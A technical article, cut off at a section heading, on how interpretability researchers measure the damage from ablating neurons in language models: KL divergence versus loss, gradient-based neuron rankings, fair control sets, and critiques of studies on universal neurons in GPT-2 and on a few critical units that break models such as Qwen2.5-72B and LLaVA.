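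KL can't cancel in this way, because it is never negative at any position. But it hardly reflects changes to a token that the model already gave a very low probability, a weakness McDougall and colleagues also discuss. If the correct token's probability falls from 0.0001 to 0.00005 and the rest of the distribution keeps its proportions, the loss on that token rises by 0.69 nats but the KL divergence is only about 0.00002. In their data, tokens with a sizeable change in loss and almost no KL were more common than the reverse.

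In another experiment, they ablated only the head's indirect effect, which passes through later layers. Loss rose about twice as much as when they left intact the connection to a second copy-suppressing head in the next layer. But the KL divergence hardly differed between the two cases, which surprised them.

The paper's headline figure of 76.9% therefore depends on the choice of KL. The 82% figure is a fair estimate of how much of the head's average benefit comes from copy suppression. For predicting how the head affects the loss on a particular token, 45% is more appropriate, although it rises to 73.3% for the 1% of tokens with the most extreme changes in loss.

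A single pair of runs yields all of these measures, so there is little reason to report only one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends computing many metrics and looking briefly at each. It describes KL as a good choice for comparing a model's full output, but when metrics disagree on a specific task, it favors the logit difference over the others. The logit difference is the gap between the logits of two candidate answers, such as "Mary" and "John", and ignores every other token.

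### Change without harm

KL is the natural choice for testing whether a model uses a unit at all. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) preferred it to perplexity in *All Bark and No Bite* because they wanted to know how much the predictions changed, not how good they were.

Cosine similarity, a common way of comparing two words inside a model, is the dot product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. In tests, a few coordinates of the residual stream dominated it. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates account for 97% of the average similarity between two random tokens. In layer 11 of XLNet, another early transformer, one coordinate accounts for 99.6%. If those coordinates also dominated the model's behaviour, cosine similarity would still be a sensible measure of what the model represents.

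Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed each coordinate in the last four layers of four models, one at a time, and averaged KL(P‖Q) over 10,000 predictions on Wikipedia text. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. Dominant coordinates often had more effect than ordinary ones, but far less than in proportion to their share of the similarity. This mismatch was milder in BERT, which fills in masked words.

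A large coordinate can have little effect because the unembedding may give it almost no weight, or almost the same weight for every token. Adding the same amount to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. However, Timkey and van Schijndel's method did not completely remove the coordinate. They set its two parameters in the normalisation step to zero, but the model applies those parameters after computing the vector's scale, which the large coordinate still affected.

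Size looks like a better guide in a later experiment. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, zeroed every last-layer coordinate that had extreme values on at least half of their inputs, between 4 and 38 per model. In six of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, next-token accuracy fell by 4.7 to 19.2 percentage points. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed it by more than 0.1 points. In the other two models, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, zeroing the extreme coordinates had little effect either.

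Removing four coordinates from OPT-13B lowered its accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%, but the number of different tokens it predicted across the same 50,000 contexts rose from 7,911 to 9,026. The coordinates had clearly been influencing what the model predicted. Accuracy changes only if the number of correct top guesses changes, and the median loss also rose only slightly, from 1.9 to 2.0 nats. Macocco and colleagues did not report the KL divergence, which would have measured the change in predictions directly.

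### How large is a KL of 0.02?

A value in nats means little by itself, but Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on how far the probabilities can have moved. Let TV be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. It gives the total amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. Then

TV ≤ √(KL/2)

A KL of 0.001 nats means that at most 2.2 percentage points of probability have moved, and a KL of 0.02 means at most 10 points. For the three-token example, the bound is 21 points and the actual shift is 20. The inequality also holds for averages over positions, because the square root of an average is at least as large as the average of the square roots. So an average KL of 0.02 nats limits the average shift to 10 points, although the shift at an individual position can be much larger. At 2 nats or more, the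 bound is at least 100 points and gives no information.

The inequality works in only one direction, because a small shift in probability can produce a large KL. If the intact model gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the ablated model gives it 10⁻²⁰, the KL is about 0.40 nats, although only one percentage point of probability has moved. KL(P‖Q) is very sensitive to tokens that have some probability in the intact model but almost none in the ablated one. It has no upper limit, and it becomes infinite if rounding makes the ablated probability exactly zero.

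The order of P and Q matters for the same reason. If an ablation turns a prediction that is undecided between two tokens, (0.5, 0.5), into a nearly certain one, (0.99, 0.01), KL(P‖Q) is 1.61 nats. The reverse change gives only 0.64 nats, although the same amount of probability moves. Ranking neurons by KL(P‖Q) therefore gives more weight to neurons that keep a model from being overconfident than to neurons that make it confident. Ranking by KL(Q‖P) would favour the second group.

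Most researchers compute KL(P‖Q), where P is the intact model's distribution and Q is the ablated model's, including Elimadi, McDougall and colleagues, and Timkey and van Schijndel. There is a good reason to put P first, because KL(P‖Q) is the expected increase in loss if the true next-token probabilities exactly match P.

### Averages and tails

Studies usually report either measure as an average, which a few large values can determine almost entirely. Elimadi compared two retrained versions of GPT-2 Small, one of them trained to withstand small malicious changes to its inputs. The ablated units were features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few learned directions. For each version, Elimadi zeroed the 100 features that scored highest on a task like the one about Mary and John, and measured the KL divergence for each feature.

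In the ordinary version, the median KL was about 0.001 nats, and the 90th percentile was 0.018 to 0.020. The mean was between 0.0054 and 0.0109, or roughly five to twelve times the median, depending on which of three autoencoders Elimadi used. The two versions had nearly the same median and differed mainly in the top tenth of features. Their means were so unstable that the comparison reversed for one of the three autoencoders. Reporting only the mean would have made the effect of a few influential features look typical of all 100, while the median would have missed those features.

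Researchers can also look for the most damaging combination of removals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weight matrices into components and treats a component as unnecessary for an input if the KL divergence from the original output stays small when the component is wholly or partly removed. The method tries random combinations of removals and also searches for the worst one. This test is much stricter than requiring a low average KL divergence, because a component fails if any combination the search finds changes the output substantially.

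### Which text?

The measured damage depends as much on the choice of text as on the formula. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 3 nats on one token in a thousand and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, the average loss rises by 0.003 nats. The same neuron would look essential on texts chosen to contain many such tokens. Averaging dilutes KL divergence in the same way.

Even a broad sample of text gives some tokens far more weight than others. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that measures how well language models fit many kinds of text, found that 5% of the vocabulary accounts for roughly half of the total loss. These tokens are easier to predict than rare ones on average, but they contribute this much because they occur so often. A neuron that helps predict chemical names would need a very large effect on those names to noticeably change the average loss.

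Loss needs a text with a known continuation, whereas KL needs only a context, so KL can score an ablation on text that the model writes itself. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) had the intact model write a 100-token response to each prompt in a set, some of them open-ended with no correct answer. They then ran the ablated model over the same responses and averaged KL(P‖Q) over the tokens.

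The ablated model didn't generate any text in this comparison. If it had, any differences after the first word that differed from the original would have reflected the different contexts as well as the ablation. However, the method can't show how an ablated model's errors build up when it continues from its own mistakes.

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ablated attention heads, or in one model "experts" (alternative MLP blocks selected separately for each token), starting with the most synergistic. Synergy roughly means that two units together carry information that neither carries alone. In all four models, this changed the output more than removing units in random order. KL divergence doesn't show whether the change was for the worse, so they also measured accuracy on mathematics problems, which have correct answers. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the units reduced accuracy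 more than adding it to random ones.

Scoring on the model's own text also has a mathematical justification, because the expected rise in loss equals KL(P‖Q) if the intact model generates the text by sampling from its full distribution. P is then the true distribution of the next token, so D = P. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) studies how best to estimate the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts, which nobody can compute exactly because there are infinitely many possible texts.

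The simplest way to estimate the KL divergence is to sample texts from the original model and average ln(P/Q) over them, where P and Q are now the probabilities of the whole text. For each text, ln(P/Q) is the total rise in loss over its tokens. This estimate is right on average but very noisy, and it can be negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. Amini and colleagues sum the exact next-token KL at each position along the same texts. They prove that this is also right on average and never noisier than the simple estimate, and it takes no more computation. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cut each text off after 100 tokens and divide this sum by the number of tokens.

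### The uniform-guess mark

A model that gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size. Its loss, ln(vocabulary size), is a natural reference point: 10.8 nats for GPT-2 (50,257 tokens) and 11.8 for Llama 3 (128,256). Any model worth using stays below this loss, but an ablated model can exceed it, even though *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) calls the vocabulary size an upper bound on a language model's perplexity.

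A model that had lost all information about the context could still give common words more probability than rare ones, which would keep its loss below what it would get by spreading probability evenly over all tokens. If it had also lost its information about word frequencies, an even spread would be the best it could do. A loss above that level means that the model gives the tokens that actually come next less than an even share on average (strictly, a geometric average), so it is putting too much probability on wrong ones. Missing information alone doesn't force a model to do that. The later layers must be treating the altered residual stream as evidence for something false, an effect that Li and Janson call spoofing.

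Macocco and colleagues produced all three cases by zeroing nearly the whole last layer and keeping only a few coordinates. When they kept random coordinates, the median loss was close to the mark in every model (11.7 nats in Llama 3, for example). When they kept only the extreme coordinates, which in most of the models favour common words such as "the", the median loss was usually below the mark. In OLMo 2, it was 7.8 nats, against a mark of 11.5. But in stable-12b, which has the same vocabulary size as OLMo 2, it was 27.8 nats, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of about one in a trillion. Random coordinates should carry even less useful information, yet keeping them in stable-12b gave a median loss of only 11.4 nats.

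The mark is useful for judging averages over many tokens but much less useful for judging a single token, since every confident model is sometimes badly wrong. In the same experiment, the intact Gemma-9B had a median loss of 1.4 nats but a loss of at least 14.9 on a quarter of the tokens, above its mark of 12.5. Confident errors can also be present when the average is below the mark, because good predictions on other tokens can offset them. An average far above the mark is much stronger evidence of damage, and several models had one after Qin and colleagues removed a handful of their units.

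## How are the neurons chosen, and what should they be compared with?

Nobody can test every set of neurons in a language model. GPT-2 Small's 36,864 neurons form about 679 million pairs and 8.3 trillion groups of three. Researchers therefore score each neuron, remove the highest-scoring ones, and compare the damage with the damage from removing others. They can miss the neurons that matter most if they use a poor score, or mistake ordinary neurons for special ones if they use a poor comparison.

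### Single ablations and activation size

The most direct way to score a neuron is to ablate it alone and measure the damage. This requires a separate run of the model for every neuron, so scoring all the neurons on 100,000 tokens means processing 3.7 billion tokens for GPT-2 Small and 46 billion for Llama-3.1-8B.

Single-neuron scores can also poorly predict the effect of removing several neurons at once. If two neurons do the same job, removing either one alone may do no harm, so both get low scores even if removing both would do harm. GPT-2 models have many neurons that look like copies of each other. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, counted 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. Very few neurons had nearly identical weights, though, so the apparent copies may respond differently to rarer inputs.

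Scoring neurons by activation size takes much less compute, because a single run gives the score for every neuron. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) uses a version of this score to find neurons that are consistently active while a model processes a particular language, then switches them off.

But a large activation doesn't guarantee a large effect. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 0.1 moves the residual stream by 0.2, while one with an activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 1 moves it by 0.5. Even a large movement may be in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Gurnee and colleagues expected neurons with large weights to be important, because training penalised large weights and should have kept them only where they were useful. Most of the neurons with the largest weights were fairly uninteresting,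 and mostly responded to the beginning-of-text marker.

### Activation times gradient

A gradient-based score takes the later layers into account. Let L(a) be the loss on a text as a function of one neuron's activation a at one token position, with the rest of its layer held fixed. If the replacement value r is close to a, the loss curve is nearly a straight line between them, so

L(r) − L(a) ≈ (r − a) × ∂L/∂a

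For zero ablation, r = 0 and the estimated damage is −a × ∂L/∂a, which is why researchers call the method "activation times gradient". The gradient ∂L/∂a is the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. The estimate therefore depends on how active the neuron is, which direction it writes in, and how strongly the loss responds to movement in that direction. For an ablation at many positions, the estimated damage is the sum of the estimates at each position.

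A single backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons and takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Scoring every neuron in GPT-2 Small on a text therefore takes about as long as three forward passes, compared with 36,864 for testing the neurons one at a time.

The estimate can be badly wrong when r is far from a. Suppose only two tokens are possible, the correct one has a logit 8 higher than the other, and a single neuron in the last layer produces this whole difference. The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9997, so the loss is close to zero and its slope is only −0.000335 per unit of the logit difference. The estimate is that removing the neuron raises the loss by 8 × 0.000335 = 0.0027 nats. Removing it actually makes the two tokens equally likely and raises the loss by 0.693 nats, about 260 times as much.

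If a neuron affects the logits linearly, the estimate can never be too high, because the loss is a convex function of the logits and its curve lies on or above its tangents. An overestimate therefore requires a nonlinear step between the neuron and the logits. Suppose the neuron's activation is a, and a later neuron outputs a − 2 when a is above 2 and 0 otherwise. At a = 2.5, the later neuron outputs 0.5 and the slope is 1. Following the tangent to a = 0 gives a drop of 2.5 in the later neuron's output, but the actual drop is only 0.5.

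*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, scores neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, by multiplying the difference between a neuron's activations on two prompts by the gradient. The score was good at picking out candidates, but it overestimated the effect of larger interventions. The post attributes these overestimates to normalisation and to interactions in later layers. This was a 20-hour project on one model with a small number of prompts, so it is weak evidence of how large the errors usually are.

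One remedy is to measure the slope at several points between a and r and average the results. In the example with two tokens, the slopes with the lead at 7, 5, 3 and 1 give an estimate of 0.648 nats, close to the true 0.693. However, moving each neuron separately takes more computation than ablating it, which would give the exact answer. Moving all the neurons in a layer together takes less computation, but the estimates then divide the effect of removing the whole layer among its neurons.

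Gradients also miss neurons that nearly duplicate each other. If either of two neurons is enough to keep a later neuron fully active, a small change in one of them has almost no effect, so both get scores near zero. Gradients also can't estimate KL divergence, as Elimadi pointed out. The method is best used as a filter, to reduce tens of thousands of neurons to a few hundred candidates for ablation.

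### Why a ranking gives only an upper bound

After ranking the neurons, researchers often remove the top one, then the top two, then the top three, until the damage crosses some threshold. If that happens at the tenth neuron, the smallest set that causes that much damage has at most ten neurons, but it may have far fewer.

Suppose removing neuron A or neuron B alone raises the loss by 0.3 nats, and removing C or D alone raises it by 0.1. C and D are redundant, so removing both raises the loss by 2.0 nats, and all other effects add up. Removing the neurons in order of their individual effects raises the loss by a total of 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and then 2.6 nats. It therefore takes four neurons to cross a threshold of 1 nat, even though removing only C and D would cross it.

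Recomputing the scores after each removal doesn't help in this example, because removing B still appears to do more damage than removing C or D once A is gone. Working backwards does help. With all four neurons removed, the researcher can restore A and B and the damage is still 2.0 nats, but restoring C as well would reduce it to 0.1. This leaves C and D, a set with no unnecessary members, although a smaller set with entirely different members might exist. Proving that no three neurons in GPT-2 Small can cause the damage would require ruling out all 8.3 trillion groups of three.

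Qin and colleagues used a noise-based ranking to find three units whose removal wrecked a 72-billion-parameter model. Three is an upper bound on the number needed, since fewer might have been enough. This shows that the model is fragile, but a large upper bound would be poor evidence that a model is robust. If it takes 2,000 removals to damage a model, the model may be hard to damage, or the ranking may be bad.

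### What makes a fair control?

Removing any 2,000 neurons usually does some harm. Researchers also ablate a control set to find out how much of the harm is specific to the chosen set. Ideally, the two sets differ only in the property the researchers want to test.

The two sets should have the same number of neurons, since KL divergence can grow with the square of the number removed.

The comparison neurons should also come from the same layers as the chosen neurons, in the same proportions, because the model depends on some layers far more than others. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, zeroed one whole layer at a time, including its attention heads, in four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. They measured the KL divergence on a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Removing the first layer severely damaged the models' predictions,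 spreading the probability thinly over many tokens. Removing a middle layer did far less damage. In general, the models kept 72–95% of their accuracy when Lad and colleagues deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent ones.

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the embedding, so without it the rest of the network receives input unlike anything it was trained on. They also removed MLP blocks alone from GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B, and found that KL rose in the final layers. These experiments removed far more than a small set of neurons, so they don't show how sensitive a layer is to losing 50 or 100 neurons. But they make it quite likely that removing a set with many first-layer neurons will do more damage than removing a random set from the whole model, even if the neurons in the first set are ordinary for their layer.

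Fair controls should also resemble the chosen neurons in the size of their activations and the length of their output vectors. Gradient-based rankings favour neurons with large activations. In the Gemma project described in *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, the top-ranked neurons had peak activations about twice as high as the average neuron's, relative to their usual spread. Comparing them with random neurons would partly mean comparing large activations with small ones.

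Matching controls by the size of the vectors they write can hide a real difference, however. If the chosen neurons matter because their vectors are large, ablating the controls may do just as much damage. An engineer who wants to know which neurons are safe to delete should therefore compare them with randomly chosen neurons. Size-matched controls are needed to test whether neurons matter because of what they respond to.

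Gurnee and colleagues tested a neuron in GPT-2 Medium's last layer that seems to adjust the model's confidence. They compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers, which is a reasonable match for depth. But they excluded neurons in the top tenth for weight size from the comparison group, and the tested neuron had the 15th largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons. Some of the difference between it and the controls could therefore come from the size of its weights alone.

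One random control set is rarely enough. Suppose removing any one of ten particular neurons ruins GPT-2 Small. A random set of 2,000 neurons would include at least one of the ten about 43% of the time, so a single draw could make random removal look either disastrous or harmless. Many draws show the range of outcomes. The number of draws also limits how strong a claim the researcher can make. If the chosen set is no different from a random one, it will do more damage than all of three control sets one time in four, but more than all of 99 control sets only one time in a hundred.

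Finally, researchers should choose the neurons on one set of texts and measure the damage on another. Suppose that ablating any single neuron in GPT-2 Small has no effect on the loss, but each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.001 nats. Ablating the 100 neurons with the highest scores would appear to raise the loss by about 0.003 nats each, because the highest of the 36,864 scores are those with the largest positive errors. On fresh text, their average effect would be close to zero. This also happens to a lesser degree when the effects are real, so measuring the damage on the texts used for choosing nearly always overestimates it.

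### Neurons that recur in separately trained models

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, chose neurons that recur across five GPT-2 Small models, without first measuring the damage from ablating them. Stanford researchers had trained the models from different random starting weights. If five models independently develop a neuron that responds to the same things, it seems reasonable to guess that the neuron does something useful.

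The criterion comes from Gurnee and colleagues. They ran a reference model and four others on the same 100 million tokens, and for each neuron in the reference model they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. A high correlation alone could be misleading, since each neuron has tens of thousands of possible matches. They therefore repeated the search after multiplying the activations in each layer of the other model by a random matrix, which replaces the neurons with random mixtures of them that carry much the same information.

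The score, which Gurnee and colleagues call the excess correlation, is

excess = average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

If a neuron's correlation with its best matches averages 0.80, and its correlation with mixtures averages 0.25, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess is above 0.5, although they acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. By this standard, 4.16% of neurons in their GPT-2 Small reference model were universal, compared with about 1.3% (1,253 of 98,304) in GPT-2 Medium. They take this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

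Many of the universal neurons have clear interpretations. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word, and appears mainly in the first two layers. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron that responds most to the letter itself and next most to tokens starting with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics such as places in Canada. In the later layers, almost all universal neurons raise or lower the probability of a recognisable group of tokens, such as years.

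Nandan and colleagues changed the criterion slightly. They used 5 million tokens to compare the reference model with each of the other four separately, and called a neuron universal with respect to a model if its excess correlation with that model was above 0.5. This gave four overlapping sets of neurons instead of one, and a neuron needs a good match in only one other model to be in a set. The change probably makes little difference for most of these neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons' best correlations varied by only about 0.1 between the most and least similar models.

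The table gives the average share of neurons that Nandan and colleagues found at three points in training, for their main threshold and for two others they tried as a check.

| Excess correlation above | 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 300,000 steps | Neurons at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% | 10.99% | 11.33% | about 4,180 |
| 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.56% | 5.71% | about 2,100 |
| 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.35% | 2.41% | about 890 |

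Most of the universal neurons had already appeared by 100,000 steps, a quarter of the way through training. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

Nandan and colleagues then zeroed the universal neurons, and both the loss and the average KL divergence rose substantially. Removing the non-universal neurons produced "minimal change" at all three checkpoints. When they repeated the ablations one layer at a time, removing the first layer's universal neurons had by far the largest effect on both measures. Removing non-universal neurons from any single layer had little effect. The pattern was the same at the other two thresholds. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

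These results come from the July 2025 first version of the paper. The abstract of a revised version reports five checkpoints and mentions loss but not KL divergence.

### Did the control really remove 95% of the neurons?

The paper describes its control as "all non-universal neurons". At 300,000 steps, that would be 94.3% of the MLP neurons, or about 34,760. Each has 1,537 parameters, so removing them would delete about 53 million of GPT-2 Small's 124 million parameters, or 43%. If this produced minimal change, anyone could shrink GPT-2 Small by nearly half without retraining it, which would be a much bigger finding than the paper's conclusion that universal neurons are important.

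Lad and colleagues' results also make it hard to believe. Their models typically lost between 5% and 28% of their accuracy when a single layer was missing or out of place, whereas the control would remove the equivalent of more than 11 of GPT-2 Small's 12 MLP blocks at once. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because Lad and colleagues removed whole layers, including universal neurons and attention heads, which could in principle account for all the damage. But then the 2,100 neurons left by the control would have to do nearly everything the MLP blocks do.

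The result is even more surprising because the neurons' activations were set to zero. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons usually have little activation and are occasionally very active, while the inputs to other neurons' activation functions roughly follow a bell curve. If such an input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a GELU neuron's average activation is 0.28. A neuron whose input is usually near −3 has a typical activation of only −0.004. Zeroing the ordinary neurons would therefore also remove a steady contribution that later layers adapted to during training.

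A more likely explanation is that the control run removed only a sample of the non-universal neurons, perhaps 2,100 to match the number of universal ones. Removing that many ordinary neurons could easily have a small effect. However, the paper doesn't mention sampling, and it says "all" both for the whole model and for the separate layers. Nandan and colleagues also argue that the result is more impressive because only about 5% of neurons are universal, which makes most sense if they believed they were comparing that 5% with all the rest. A programming error that left most of the control neurons untouched would also fit this evidence.

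Nandan and colleagues say that they zeroed the neurons' "MLP outputs", which could mean the activations of hidden units or coordinates of the block's output. But a layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 hidden units and only 768 output coordinates, so most neurons have no coordinate of their own to zero. Counting the activations that the code set to zero in each run would show which they meant.

What the experiment shows depends on which neurons the control removed. If it removed all the other neurons, the universal neurons and attention are together nearly sufficient for the model's predictions. If it removed an equal number of random neurons, the experiment shows only that universal neurons matter more than ordinary ones. If it removed hardly any neurons, the experiment has no real control and shows only that zeroing about 2,100 neurons harms the model.

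### Were the layers and sizes comparable?

When all universal neurons are compared with non-universal neurons from the whole model, the two groups aren't matched by layer. This could matter a lot, because the most common type of universal neuron appears mainly in the first two layers, where removals may do the most damage. Testing each layer separately partly solves this problem. In the first layer, removing universal neurons did far more damage than removing other neurons from the same layer, so the layer's general sensitivity can't explain the difference, provided the control removed a reasonable number of neurons.

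The comparison between layers is less convincing. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons in the first layer encode especially critical low-level information. But the first layer may contain more universal neurons than most others, in which case removing them all would do more damage even if each one were no more important. Any sufficiently large disturbance in the first layer also passes through eleven more layers that were not trained on such input. Zeroing the same number of universal neurons in every layer and, for comparison, the same number of non-universal ones would distinguish between these explanations.

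The paper doesn't describe matching the random neurons to the universal ones by activation size or output-weight norm. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons typically have larger weights than other neurons in the same layer, and that they fire less often but reach much higher activations when they do. Even an equal number of random neurons from the same layer would therefore usually write smaller vectors at the tokens where the universal neurons fire. Some of the extra damage from ablating universal neurons could come from this difference in size, whether or not the neurons have counterparts in other models.

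Near-copies give universal neurons another advantage. If a model has four neurons that respond to the same word, all four are likely to have good matches in other models, so ablating the universal set removes them together. A random control set of 2,100 neurons contains about 6% of the model's neurons and would almost never include all four, so the neurons that remain can often still do what the ablated ones did.

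Randomly chosen control neurons, matched by layer, activation and output norm, would deal with the first two problems. For every universal neuron, a researcher could pick a non-universal one from the same layer with a similar average squared activation and an output vector of similar length, then repeat the draw 99 times. To deal with near-copies, the control sets would also need groups of neurons whose activations are strongly correlated within the model. If ablating the universal neurons still did more damage than ablating any control set, it would be hard to attribute the difference to their layer or the size of their output.

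## How can removing a handful of neurons ruin a whole model?

Nandan and colleagues zeroed about 2,100 neurons to damage GPT-2 Small. Qin and colleagues zeroed three units in Qwen2.5-72B, a model almost 600 times as large, and it could no longer write a sentence. The three units seem to write a few enormous, nearly constant numbers into the residual stream, and the later layers can't work properly without them. That is probably why removing the units does so much damage, rather than because the model's language ability resides in them.

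### Three units, 21 models

To find the units, Qin and colleagues start with a 30-token passage from Wikipedia. They run the model on it once, then another 100 times with random noise in the embeddings. Each unit's importance score is its average change in activation:

importance = average over the noisy runs of |clean activation − noisy activation|

They then zero the highest-scoring unit, the top two, the top three and so on, until perplexity on the passage is at least ten times its original value. Finally, they measure the damage on other text.

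In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. The table shows results for four of them on Wikipedia articles. The last column gives each model's uniform-guess mark.

| Model | Units zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Loss after (nats) | Uniform guess (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | 50.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ | 15.2 | 11.8 |
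| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 2.24 × 10⁴ | 10.0 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

In Qin and colleagues' results, only Gemma-7B's perplexity rose by as much as 20 orders of magnitude. Qwen2.5-72B's rose about 2,200-fold, a little over three orders of magnitude, although they say in their abstract that a 72-billion-parameter model's perplexity rises by up to 20.

The paper calls all of these outcomes a collapse, but they are very different. Gemma-7B's loss is four times that of a uniform guess, so the ablated model must be confidently predicting wrong tokens. Ten of the 21 models end up with a higher loss than a uniform guess would give. Qwen2.5-32B's loss stays far below that level, so the model keeps much of its ability to predict text. Even with 1,000 units removed, its perplexity on the short passage had not risen a hundredfold. Model size doesn't explain the differences,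 since Qwen2.5 needs three removals at 0.5 billion parameters, 45 at 32 billion and three at 72 billion.

The damage often comes suddenly. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained by DeepSeek, for the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one unit removed and 0.46 with two removed. With three removed, the probability fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

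Three models of 70 billion parameters or more also scored zero on seven benchmarks after ablation, but they may still have had the relevant knowledge. One benchmark consists of science questions with four possible answers. Random guessing would score about 25%, so a score of zero means that the model gave no readable answers. Llama-3.3-70B answered every sample question with a string of backslashes. On two of the benchmarks, Qin and colleagues checked only whether a response contained something that looked like code or mathematical reasoning, and the ablated models still scored zero.

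The critical units hardly depend on the text used to find them. In the DeepSeek model, 16 passages in five languages all gave the same three units. The units also remain critical after further training. Seven units were found in Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Removing the same units from two earlier base models ruined them too, raising the perplexity of one from 4.35 to 33 million.

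For comparison, Qin and colleagues removed up to 1,000 units at random or in order of activation size or gradient size. None of these methods did nearly as much damage in the three largest models. The gradient result has a plausible explanation, given below. The activation result is odd, because other researchers have used activation size to find equally destructive sets.

### Three out of how many?

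Most of the critical units are MLP output coordinates, not hidden neurons, and Qwen2.5-72B has far fewer than 1.1 billion of either. It isn't clear how Qin and colleagues arrived at that total. The share of critical units they report for Llama-3-8B implies a total of about 226 million units, but the model has 458,752 MLP neurons. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a very broad definition that also covers the rows or columns of the attention matrices, yet it counts only 1,245,184 units in Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same shape. In their conference slides, Qin and colleagues describe the share as a fraction of total parameters, but three out of 72 billion is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly sixty times smaller than the share they report.

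For Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the implied totals are all about 165 times the number of output coordinates of the attention and MLP matrices, so the count may include the same units many times. A more meaningful comparison for Qwen2.5-72B is with its 655,360 MLP output coordinates (80 layers of 8,192). Three of those are still only about one in 220,000.

Qin and colleagues also ablated hidden neurons in three small models by zeroing outputs of the matrices that feed the MLP's nonlinear step. Removing the ten highest-scoring neurons raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B, from 18.2 to 40.3 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 13.5 to 16.5 in Llama-3.2-3B. They call this mild, which is fair compared with a perplexity of over a million. Still, it's remarkable that removing ten of Llama-3.2-1B's 131,072 MLP neurons can quadruple its perplexity. Removing the next 90 raised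 it only to 77.6.

### Five neurons in LLaVA, thousands in InstructBLIP

In *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked for critical neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Each joins a language model of about 7 billion parameters to a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors the language model takes as input. They asked the models to describe pictures of ten kinds of object, ranked the neurons, and removed more and more of them. They stopped when perplexity jumped at least tenfold in one step and the description no longer matched the picture.

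Removing the same five hidden neurons broke LLaVA on all ten kinds of object. Perplexity rose from 2–3.3 to 7,000–10,000, and the output became empty or repetitive. Removing four coordinates of MLP outputs instead had a similar effect, while removing the same number of random neurons had almost none. The vision parts of LLaVA were much harder to break. Lu and colleagues had to remove 17–30% of the vision encoder before the descriptions stopped matching the pictures, and even then perplexity rose at most about fourfold.

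InstructBLIP needed far more neurons removed from its language model, from 1,200 for pictures of cars (0.3% of its MLP neurons) to 10,600 for pictures of trains (3%). Perplexity also rose much less, to between 63 and 355.

Lu and colleagues conclude that InstructBLIP is more robust, but they ranked the two models' neurons differently. Their score is

score = average of |gradient|^α × |activation|

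The researchers set α to 0 for LLaVA and to 1 for InstructBLIP, so they scored LLaVA's neurons by activation size alone and InstructBLIP's by activation times gradient. They also removed InstructBLIP's neurons 100 at a time, so they couldn't have found a set of five. Both models use versions of Vicuna, a chatbot fine-tuned from Meta's Llama models, as their language model, so it would be surprising if one were hundreds of times more fragile. InstructBLIP may also have a few critical neurons that the gradient-based ranking placed too low. Ranking its neurons by activation alone would be an easy way to test this.

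The location of LLaVA's critical units is the best clue to what they do. Three of the five neurons are in layer 1 and two are in layer 30, counting from zero in a model with 32 layers. The four output coordinates are split evenly between the same two layers.

### A few enormous numbers

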